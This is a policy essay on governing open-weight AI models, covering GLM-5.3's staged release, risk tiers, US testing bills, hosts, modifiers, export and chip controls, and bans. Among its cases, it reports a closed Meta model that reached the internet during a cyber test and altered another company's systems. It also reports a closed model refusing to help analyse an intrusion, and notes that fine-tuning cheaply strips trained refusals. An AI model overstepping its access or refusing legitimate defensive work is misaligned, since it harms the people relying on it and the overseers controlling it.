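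According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Hosted access opened to the public before the two weeks were over. While the weights were still unpublished, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed subscriptions from $18 a month and a public API among the ways to use the model. Z.ai had also already published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion weights. It is unclear whether the partners had tested that version.

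The main weights of Z.ai's model were due on 28 August, according to Semafor's *Anticipated release of China's Z.ai model sparks cybersecurity fears* (2026). By 6 September, the model's Hugging Face page showed about 410,000 downloads and listed 40 modified versions, nearly all of them compressed copies. A developer that changed its mind in the following week would have been too late to withdraw the weights from circulation.

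#### What outsiders can check

The model card gives scores on more than a dozen capability tests, but no results from the two weeks of safety evaluation. So outsiders cannot tell whether the partners tried malicious fine-tuning, what they found, or which result would have stopped the release. The delay may have led to useful fixes, or the partners may have found nothing that Z.ai thought important.

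According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also said it had added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, and Anthropic's researchers later removed the trained refusals cheaply. Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. Such a programme can limit what customers do on Z.ai's servers, but it cannot keep an ability from someone who has downloaded weights that contain it.

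Two weeks is also a short time for outside testing. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the release, and published its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September, when the weights were already public. Defenders had little time too. Of the 2,436 software flaws that Z.ai said its models had found, the company had disclosed 53 and still kept 2,383 under embargo in August (news.baeke.info, 2026). An embargo usually gives a program's maintainers time to write a fix in private, so some of those flaws may already have had fixes. But users had probably not installed fixes for most of them by the end of the month.

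UK AISI and CAISI published joint test results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the hosted model and four days before it published the weights. One finding was that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The two institutes could run only a selection of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. Still, they showed that government testers can publish findings within a week of a hosted launch, before anyone can download the weights.

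Z.ai gave safety as its reason for waiting but published no results from the wait. In Moonshot's case, the institutes published results, but Moonshot had no duty to act on them. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. This is a real change in practice, although Concordia is not a neutral judge because it later published the framework with Z.ai.

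It is hard to say which zone GLM-5.3 belonged in when its weights were released. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of staged access. Their green zone requires that the risk from versions without safeguards also be acceptable. Z.ai may have judged that it was, perhaps because defenders would gain more than attackers, but it has not published a safety case that would let anyone examine that judgement.

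### Is yellow only a polite word for unsafe?

A critic could say the three zones just add a middle category to safe and unsafe. That is true for the narrow question of whether to publish the weights today, because only green means yes. The yellow zone also gives an indecisive or commercially minded developer somewhere to put any difficult case.

The middle tier is still useful because it changes what the developer does next. After a simple verdict of "unsafe", the model might sit untested on a company's servers. A yellow verdict should start a period in which researchers examine the model, defenders use it, and the developer looks for a way to lower the risk. This only works if the developer names the evidence that would end the period. Without a stated test, a model could pass through a two-week wait without anyone learning whether it had become safer to publish.

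The zones also improve on "safe" and "unsafe" because they apply to a release rather than a model. An assessor can, without contradiction, rate the coding model in the example green as a service and yellow as a download. "Safe" and "unsafe" tend to hide that difference because they sound like permanent properties of the weights.

### Keeping restricted weights restricted

Restricted weights can leak, as LLaMA's did within two weeks. Özcan and colleagues suggest that recipients could be required to meet security standards like those for medical databases. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a single leaked copy of a model's weights gives everyone access to a model the developer meant for a few laboratories. When a medical file is stolen, the people in it are exposed, but the rest of the database can still be protected.

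The other suggestion, a sandbox, handles the risk of leaks better than verified downloads. Researchers working on the developer's computers can run experiments and perhaps fine-tune the model without downloading a copy. The developer still has to guard against theft, but in one place instead of fifty. A developer that would regard a leak as a disaster shouldn't distribute the weights at all, so verified downloads are best kept for models whose leak would be unfortunate but tolerable.

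Any form of restricted access also leaves people out. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may find it much harder than a professor at a famous university to prove who he is and why he wants a model, although he may have more use for one that finds flaws. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may fit no safe tier and that most of the world would then go without them. If the thresholds turned out to be too strict, the people who went without would lose a lot, and they would probably have had no say in setting those thresholds.

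### Who puts a model in its zone

Under the framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer classifies its own model. The developer wants customers and publicity, so it has a reason to rate the model green. Tse and colleagues reduce this problem by calling for outside audits, with full access to the weights, of models that are more capable than the best closed ones. But the open-weight models of 2026 have mostly trailed the best closed models, so few would trigger the requirement. Tse and colleagues also do not settle who is responsible when somebody modifies a published model and does harm with it.

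Özcan and colleagues would have institutes publish the thresholds instead of leaving them to developers, which is a better answer in principle. They criticise Meta for publishing its Llama 4 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework. But their plan depends on institutes being able and willing to do this work. When they wrote, Singapore's institute was more interested in particular applications than in the most advanced models, and the future of the American one was uncertain. Publishing thresholds also doesn't give an institute the power to block a release. In a later article, Özcan and colleagues expect rules to develop gradually from voluntary efforts into binding law.

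#### One developer's restraint

Even an honest risk classification constrains only the developer that makes it. Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Claude Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high risk of helping with weapons of mass destruction. Meanwhile, DeepSeek had published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on a general index of ability. That index doesn't measure weapons risk, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous, but no common standard existed for comparing their risks. Within weeks of OpenAI's release of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

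Safety practice was still uneven a year later. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which are based in three different parts of the world. Suppose five developers can build a certain dangerous model, and each has an 80% chance of holding back its weights. If they decide independently, the chance that all five hold back is

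$$0.8^5 \approx 33\%$$

The developers are unlikely to decide independently, which makes things worse in one way. Tse and colleagues count a release as adding little risk if it repeats what others already offer, so after the first developer publishes, the other four can reclassify their own models as green. The least careful developer can therefore change the zone for everyone, and the developers that waited have lost customers in the meantime.

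Restraint by one developer still gives defenders some time, but it is much more valuable when several developers apply the same tiers. Özcan and colleagues hope that the international network of safety institutes will agree on common standards. The Chinese government could impose common standards on its developers, though Webster concluded that it had so far accepted the risks of their open releases.

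### Thresholds without numbers

Tse and colleagues ask assessors for a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions and set no score at which a model is rated yellow. By contrast, the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, commits signatories to "clear and measurable thresholds" for each serious risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

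There is a case for assigning tiers by judgement rather than by a fixed score. A fixed score leaves out resilience, so a model would get the same result before and after hospitals repaired their software. Scores also become less meaningful as models improve. GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5 differed by less than one percentage point on the flaw-finding test that Z.ai reported, so a threshold on that test would have put them in the same tier, even though Mythos 5 was far better at building attacks.

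But a category helps only if assessors can establish whether a case belongs in it when the decision is due. One honest assessor could rate the coding model in the example green and another could rate it yellow, and neither could show that the other was wrong. A dishonest assessor could look at the results first and then decide how much society can absorb. Tse and colleagues call for periodic reviews of whether rising abilities have shifted the appropriate threshold, but reviewers can't detect a shift unless someone wrote down the original threshold.

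Developers could fix much of this without waiting for a universal threshold. Before testing begins, a developer could publish the tests it will use, the result that would put its model in the yellow zone, and its assumptions about how fast defenders can respond. For the coding model, it might say that it will withhold the weights if malicious fine-tuning produces more than 20 successful attacks, unless most hospitals have begun installing patches within a week. Outsiders could object to the limit of 20, and the developer could choose a different one for its next model. But if testing produced 27 successful attacks and the developer then raised the limit to 30, outsiders would notice.

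## The same safety tests for open and closed models

One way to stop developers from changing their own limits is to have a government set the test. In the best-known version, only models above a certain level of ability would have to go through safety tests before release, whether or not their developers planned to publish the weights. The idea became prominent in July 2026 during an argument over a possible American ban on Chinese open-weight models.

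### The letter of 24 July

According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the White House had considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared harm to innovation stopped this and several similar plans, but the rise of Moonshot's Kimi models strengthened the officials who wanted restrictions.

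On Friday 24 July, a group of technology companies published an open letter against such restrictions, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The original has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face, but reported numbers differ because others kept joining. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, so a Friday headline about the AI giants breaking with OpenAI was out of date by Monday. PPC Land counted 77 names and dated them all to 24 July, although most are missing from the original. By 2 August the total was 235, including Amazon, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development*. Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign.

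The signatories granted that developers lose control of weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can breach or misuse them and outsiders may be unable to detect their failures. This is true, but an unsafe closed model can still be safer than the same model with public weights.

Their argument about concentration is stronger. If a few closed models serve most of the economy, each becomes a single point of failure, and a few companies control a technology that everyone else needs. The June order against Fable 5, which cut off customers around the world, illustrates the danger. Whoever can recall a dangerous model can also cut people off from a useful one, and publishing the weights removes both powers.

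Open weights only partly spread this power. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and thousands of hospitals running the same downloaded model would share its faults. But the hospitals could keep running it if its developer went bankrupt or got into a dispute with the government.

Both camps had money at stake. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run downloaded models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition", as PPC Land reported.

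### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in a post that Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that a ban would not address his main fears. Legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be planning an attack, so stopping them from using Chinese models would mostly protect American AI companies from competition.

Amodei also worried about concentrated power, but mainly in the hands of authoritarian governments. He feared that such a government would build stronger models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. Whether it published the weights would not matter, because the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret and gave only to its army.

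He asked for three measures instead. The first was to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, whose own production is limited. This would also slow the training of models outside American jurisdiction. The second was action against large-scale distillation, which lets a developer with fewer chips trail the leaders by only months. Anthropic bans accounts it catches doing this, but often only after they have copied a great deal. The letter's signatories also accepted targeted legal measures against unlawful copying, though they warned against treating ordinary distillation as theft.

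Amodei's third measure was mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). He wrote that any extra risk from open models should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

The letter did not discuss mandatory tests, but its signatories wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This sounds close to Amodei's position, except on timing. A test before release can only predict harm, while a government that waits for harm will be too late to keep the weights private.

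### What Congress is considering

By 4 December 2026 Congress had passed none of the main proposals for such testing. The most detailed early proposal was the FRONTIER Act. Members of both parties introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts heavier duties on larger companies.

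A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would look for "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough for each model's benefits to outweigh that risk, and report at least every six months.

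The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this would be the only power federal officials could use to restrict a model on these grounds. They therefore could not lawfully cite imminent catastrophe to repeat the June order, which relied on export controls.

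The bill does not exempt open models, and publishing the weights of a hosted model can count as a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. However, the developer may publish its report on that assessment at the same time as the weights, so a reader who found a serious problem in the report would be too late to prevent the release.

Emergency orders would have a similar limit. They would cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of a suspended model, but bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. An order issued before release could keep the weights private, while one issued a month after release could make the developer take down its own copy but would probably not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

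LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the July bill was still before a House committee in September. Trahan has since revised it, and two stronger proposals have followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

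Companies have made proposals too. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory tests based on capability, including checks of a model's alignment before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). In October, a draft bill Anthropic had been circulating leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticised the bill for letting evaluators certify themselves and for requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a court before blocking a model. Anthropic later said it would revise the part on state laws.

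| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | The government | Revised since July |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | The government, which must approve each release | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside companies | The Commerce Secretary | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court | Leaked, under revision |

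The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its evaluators would test models even before companies used them internally, and the models would have to meet federal safety standards. But as Hashim and colleagues point out, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If open-weight models stay about five months behind, today's best closed models will have had open equivalents for more than a year by then.

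The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a body called the SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Equal tests, unequal effects

Treating open and closed models alike is harder than it sounds, because "the same test" can mean several things. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, one for a hosted service and one for download, and the government allows a model to complete at most 20 of 50 simulated attacks. The results, all invented, depend on which safeguards the tester leaves in place:

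| What the tester examines | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| The model with its trained refusals but no filters | 12, passes | 12, passes |
| The best an attacker could get from each release | 4, passes | 30, fails |
| The model with every safeguard removed | 30, fails | 30, fails |

The first test treats the companies identically but wrongly passes the downloadable model, because users can remove its refusals. The third also treats them identically, but it keeps a well-protected service off the market and gives its provider no reason to build better filters. It is still useful for deciding how carefully to guard the weights against theft. The second applies the same sensible standard to each release, and only the downloadable model fails.

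The companies' positions differ even more after a failed test. If the hosted service had failed, its provider could have added a new filter, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. The open developer would have to remove the ability from the weights, which is difficult when the ability is hacking. Otherwise it could sell access through an API or delay the release until defenders were better prepared. The rule is therefore harder on open developers in practice, even though its wording never mentions openness.

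#### A ban by another name?

Critics can fairly call this a ban on the best open-weight models. If the number of attacks a model can complete doubles every six months, an open model that completes ten today will reach the limit of 20 in six months. Every later open model of similar quality would fail, while closed models of any strength could keep passing as long as their filters worked. The rule would then produce the concentration that the letter's signatories feared, although nobody had voted for it. Critics may also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI, which earn their money mainly from closed models, are among those asking for such tests.

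Supporters reply that the test would only measure a real difference in risk. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, a testing company's mistake let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thought it made no sense to test the new version less rigorously just because anyone would be able to download it.

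That is a good argument against exempting open models. His answer to the objection that users can strip out an open model's safeguards is less convincing. He points out that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat a closed model's safeguards too. But a closed model's provider can at least watch for both.

A safety test can affect open and closed models unequally and still be acceptable, if its limit reflects the actual danger. A weight limit on an old bridge applies to every vehicle and stops mostly lorries, but few people would call it unfair if the bridge really can't carry them. If the bridge could carry twenty tonnes and the limit were two, hauliers would reasonably wonder whether it was meant to help the railway. For a safety test's limit to reflect the danger, testers must attack the closed service as hard as criminals would, and the government must raise the limit when hospitals and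 other likely targets become better protected.

The limit should also consider the benefits of open release. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow this, because its verifiers compare risks with benefits. Suppose a hosted model has 60 units of benefit and 20 of risk, while publishing its weights would have 100 of benefit and 70 of risk. Both releases would pass because their benefits exceed their risks, although the second is much riskier. If the risk of publishing the weights were 130, only the hosted service would pass. A government that looked only at risk could easily turn the test into the ban that critics expect.

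### Which models to test

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. It becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every *h* months, a model that takes *C* operations today will have an equally able successor below the threshold *T* after

$$t = h \log_2\!\left(\frac{C}{T}\right)$$

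months. With a threshold of 10^26, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today and a halving time of 12 months (an invented figure), that happens in two years. The change can come much faster, as DeepSeek-V3 showed when it matched Llama 3.1 with far less computation.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the July text would let officials raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold but not lower it. He recommends letting them lower it too and adding a second trigger, a high score on any of several benchmarks that the Commerce Department chooses.

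King also found a gap in the definition of the largest developers, who must exceed both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A research company that had spent well over $10 billion but not yet sold anything would escape the strictest duties. The gap matters particularly for open models, because a developer that gives its weights away may earn much less than a closed rival that spent the same amount. The revenue threshold could therefore bring back an exemption for openness that the bill had left out.

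A trigger based on benchmark scores would track danger more closely than one based on compute, but it is circular, since someone has to test a model to find out whether it needs testing. Cheap screening tests could solve most of this problem if only models that scored highly then took the full examination. But a developer that ran its own screening would have a reason to do it badly. Leaving out a recommended prompt can lower a model's score, as it did for GLM-5.2. An 8% loss would lower a score of 62 to 57, below a trigger of 60. The government should therefore run some of the screening itself and use compute as a second trigger, which a developer can't avoid by choosing a poor prompt.

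### When a dangerous model passes

Even an honest tester will sometimes miss a dangerous ability, and the same error costs more when the weights are public. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and the test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and never fails a harmless one. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} \approx 2.2\%$$

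Suppose also that a dangerous model would do 5,000 units of harm as a download but only 500 as a hosted service, because the provider would eventually withdraw it. The expected harm is then about 109 units for the download and 11 for the service. If each release would bring 50 units of benefit, the government should allow the service and refuse the download, even though both models got the same result on the same test.

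A better test could change that decision. If it caught at least 91% of dangerous models instead of 80%, the download's expected harm would fall below 50 and the government could allow it. Open developers have a strong interest in more accurate tests, perhaps a stronger one than closed developers have, because an inaccurate test gives a cautious regulator a good reason to keep weights private.

Testers also need enough time. Under a framework that OpenAI proposed earlier in 2026, CAISI would have to evaluate each leading model before release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that CAISI's capacity would limit how well such a requirement works. It counts roughly five leading developers. If each released a major model every two months, they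 would release 30 a year. A single team that spent three weeks on each model could finish about 17, and the other 13 would be released without a full evaluation.

A missed deadline would matter much more for an open model, because CAISI could still ask for fixes to a closed one after launch. It would make sense to let a hosted service launch when the deadline passed but withhold the weights until the evaluation was complete. CAISI would then need a second, later deadline, because otherwise it could block an open model indefinitely by not finishing the evaluation.

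### Developers in other countries

An American testing law would apply most easily to American companies, but many of the most capable open-weight models come from China. If Meta had to hold back a model that failed the tests while Moonshot could publish an equally dangerous one, the law would make the public little safer and push American businesses to use Moonshot's models.

MacCarthy would require every model, foreign or domestic, to pass the tests before it could enter the American market. He compares this with gun laws, which do some good even though criminals break them. A ban on a model that failed would apply to the big hosting sites and cloud companies, and he expects it to drive the model underground, where ordinary users would not look for it.

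Amodei's objection to a general ban also applies to part of this plan. An intelligence service or a serious criminal group does not need a legitimate American host, because it can download the model elsewhere and keep a copy. The threat of losing market access is more useful before release. A Chinese developer that wants American customers may submit its model for testing and delay releasing the weights if the result is bad, but one that earns most of its money at home may not care about losing access.

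Amodei accepted that tests would have to be global to be effective, and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thought it might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, since a pandemic would also threaten China. MacCarthy also hoped for cooperation, on narrow technical risks in which both countries had a clear interest. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released, but only Beijing could have made Moonshot wait if the results had been worse. An international agreement would therefore need to specify which test results require a government to hold back a release.

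## Governing models after their release

Governments can still regulate what happens to the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, although no test or release tier can affect those copies. They can put duties on downstream actors, meaning anyone who hosts, modifies or builds on a model after its release. They can also regulate users and the few companies that make the chips large models run on.

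Suppose a small software company downloads GLM-5.3 to build an assistant for hospital receptionists, and a gang downloads it to break into the same hospitals' computer systems. Both take much the same steps between downloading the model and using it.

### From the repository to the user

People often download open-weight models from a repository such as Hugging Face, which can remove a model or limit it to approved accounts. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an abusive message board. A government could require repositories to do the same with any model that fails an official test. A repository can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. But changing a single weight produces a different hash, so modified versions are harder to find. People could also get the model through a torrent or a foreign site.

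#### Hosts

GLM-5.3, like GLM-5.2, should need about twelve large processors, so many users will send their requests to a company that runs the model for them. According to Open Source For You, Chinese models account for 45–46% of the business traffic through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to hosts. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse.

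A company that runs the model can read and filter prompts. A company that only rents out processors usually sees little more than the customer's account, payments and computing use, so a duty to check identities suits it better. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty for American cloud companies with foreign customers in January 2024. The White House considered making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, which is a much less targeted approach, and most hosts would probably respond by dropping the models. Liability for skipping specified checks would instead give hosts a reason to run the models carefully.

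Developers can impose conditions on hosts too. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) reports that Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could require filters in that agreement. The gang can avoid all of these controls by renting under a false name, choosing a careless host abroad or buying its own processors.

#### People who modify the model

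The software company next fine-tunes GLM-5.3 on hospital phone calls, while the gang fine-tunes away its refusals. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where *C* is the computation used in training. The new provider's duties, such as documentation, normally cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

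When both rounds of training use the same number of weights per token, the test compares numbers of tokens. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on 30 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), a modifier would become a provider after training it on another 10 trillion. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 300 million tokens, 33,000 times fewer. Neither the software company nor the gang would come near the threshold. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, calls this a blind spot, because the most dangerous modifications need very little computation.

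The one-third test is a reasonable way to decide who should write the technical documentation, since that job belongs to whoever did much of the training, but it is a poor guide to danger. A better safety rule would depend on what a modification does. It could, for instance, put duties on anyone who publishes a version with its refusals removed, though this would not affect a gang that keeps its version to itself.

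#### Application builders

The software company has a name, an address and customers, so regulators and courts can reach it easily. Gomes points to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which can make companies liable for harm caused by the modified models they deploy. The directive applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026.

A regulator also needs to know which products contain which model. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) recommends that companies keep an inventory recording each model's source, version, licence, file hashes, hosting location and owner. If testers found a hidden fault in GLM-5.3, the hospitals' supplier could use its inventory to find every affected product. But a company may not know which model it has bought, because people can rename a model and pass it on inside other products,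 as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report with the House committee on China.

#### Users

Breaking into a hospital's network is a crime whichever AI model the attacker uses. A government could also ban possession of certain models. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, proposed up to five years in prison for possessing or sharing AI tools made to produce child sexual abuse images. Unlike those tools, GLM-5.3 has many legitimate uses that a ban would harm.

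Hacking tools are a harder case. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source penetration-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Security firms need such tools too, so banning possession would also hurt defenders.

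### Export controls after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". A published file is not one of them, because American export rules generally exempt freely available software. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls even the June order against Fable 5 legally unsettled, because it is unclear whether a hosted model's reply to a foreigner counts as an export. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China's support for open weights takes advantage of this gap in American law.

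Regulating chip sales is more promising. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule on selling AI chips to third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It restricts sales to more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and requires new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers. The rule is meant to stop companies from countries such as China from training advanced models on American chips located elsewhere.

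This may delay the successor to GLM-5.3, but it will hardly stop anyone from running GLM-5.3, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Gomes describes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Twelve suitable chips, enough to run one copy of a model this size, cost about $300,000 at the time, so the network moved enough to run roughly 500 copies.

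### Controls built into chips

Gomes would add controls to the chips themselves. His main example is FlexHEG, a proposed design that puts a secure processor and an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The secure processor could prove to an inspector that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. Gomes suggests three initial rules:

1. Chips produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
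2. The most capable models run only as registered copies, which the hardware prevents people from duplicating.
3. Chips check in regularly with a licensing authority and lose some of their capabilities if they miss a check-in. Machines without an internet connection can use a stored licence that someone renews by hand.

The first rule would require a record of a new model's training, but the gang could remove GLM-5.3's refusals with a training run far too small to need one. The second conflicts with open release as people now understand it, because a developer would have to publish an encrypted file that works only on approved chips, and users could no longer copy and run it wherever they liked. It would also come too late for GLM-5.3, whose weights are already available unencrypted.

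Old chips are another problem. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year, every new chip has the controls, and no old chip wears out. The share without controls after *t* years is then

$$2^{-t}$$

or about 6% after four years. Gomes thinks incomplete coverage is still worthwhile, just as door locks are useful although they don't prevent every burglary. That is fair for large training runs, which need thousands of chips. But the number of old chips stays the same while their share falls, and the gang needs only twelve.

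Buyers would also worry about who could switch off their chips. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown too drastic, partly because it would disrupt other work on the same system, and favours slowing AI work by degrees. Gomes suggests that regional bodies such as the African Union could do the verification, so that richer countries would not control it alone. A government would still be trusting others with hardware that its hospitals depend on.

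### The gang's own machines

If the gang buys twelve old processors and runs GLM-5.3 in a warehouse, no host or application builder sees what it does. Critics of these rules are right that private use avoids every control on the route from repository to user. The usual reply is that the largest models need hardware few people have. For now, this keeps many people from running them privately, and those who rent processors leave behind at least an account and a payment record.

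That hardware is also getting cheaper, by about 30% a year according to an estimate that Gomes cites. At that rate, the $300,000 set of processors would cost about $50,000 after five years:

$$300{,}000 \times 0.7^5 \approx 50{,}000$$

After ten years it would cost about $8,500. Developers also learn to fit the same ability into smaller models. The cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Duties on hosts are therefore most useful in the first few years after a very large model's release, and regulators should not expect them to contain the model permanently.

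### Could a government ban a model?

The US government has mostly limited itself to banning models from its own computers. A defence budget bill gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models, and in October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned the company's technology from all federal civilian systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The government can enforce these bans because it can inspect its own machines. The bans serve to keep models with possible hidden faults or biases out of sensitive work, which is a narrower purpose than preventing misuse.

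A general ban would be much harder to write and enforce. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what one would even look like. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, raises the cases of an American company running a Chinese model on local servers, an American start-up's improved version, and a derivative hosted in Europe. A legislature could borrow the EU's one-third test to treat a lightly modified Chinese model as Chinese, but investigators would still have to prove where an unlabelled file came from.

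Sharma thinks a ban on downloads may also be unlawful, and points out that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but wants any licensing system to protect speech regardless.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* describes a suggestion made in July 2026 to use emergency economic powers to restrict commercial transactions involving Chinese models. But there may be no transaction with the developer to restrict. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid nothing to any Chinese model developer (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). The government would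 have to forbid using the models. Large companies would probably comply, since they have auditors and employees who might report them, but a criminal gang would not.

Supporters of restrictions have reasons beyond crime. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, published an argument that Chinese models have weak safeguards, help the Chinese military and displace American open-source developers. Displacement is a reasonable basis for industrial policy. Weak safeguards are a problem for application builders who rely on them, but these builders can add their own filters. Criminals can also strip the safeguards from American open-weight models.

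A ban would also hurt companies in the country that imposed it. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. The harm to security teams might be greater. A ban would have prevented Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2 after the July break-in. The company turned to that model only because a closed American one had refused to help analyse the intrusion, according to Just Security.

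Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Better American models would give companies a reason to switch from Chinese ones without anyone having to inspect their servers.

### Countries that rely on downloads

For many countries, downloading a model is the only realistic way to have a capable one under their own control. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in just 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors AI needs. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Foreign customers of closed models also learned from the June order how quickly they could lose access.

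An American ban on use would not bind a ministry in Kenya. But many African projects depend heavily on American cloud services, as Sharma notes, so a ban on hosting could affect them. November's chip rule may have a similar effect in Malaysia and Brazil, where it makes the hardware for running downloaded models harder to buy. Gomes warns that restrictions without an alternative push people towards informal channels and providers that nobody supervises.

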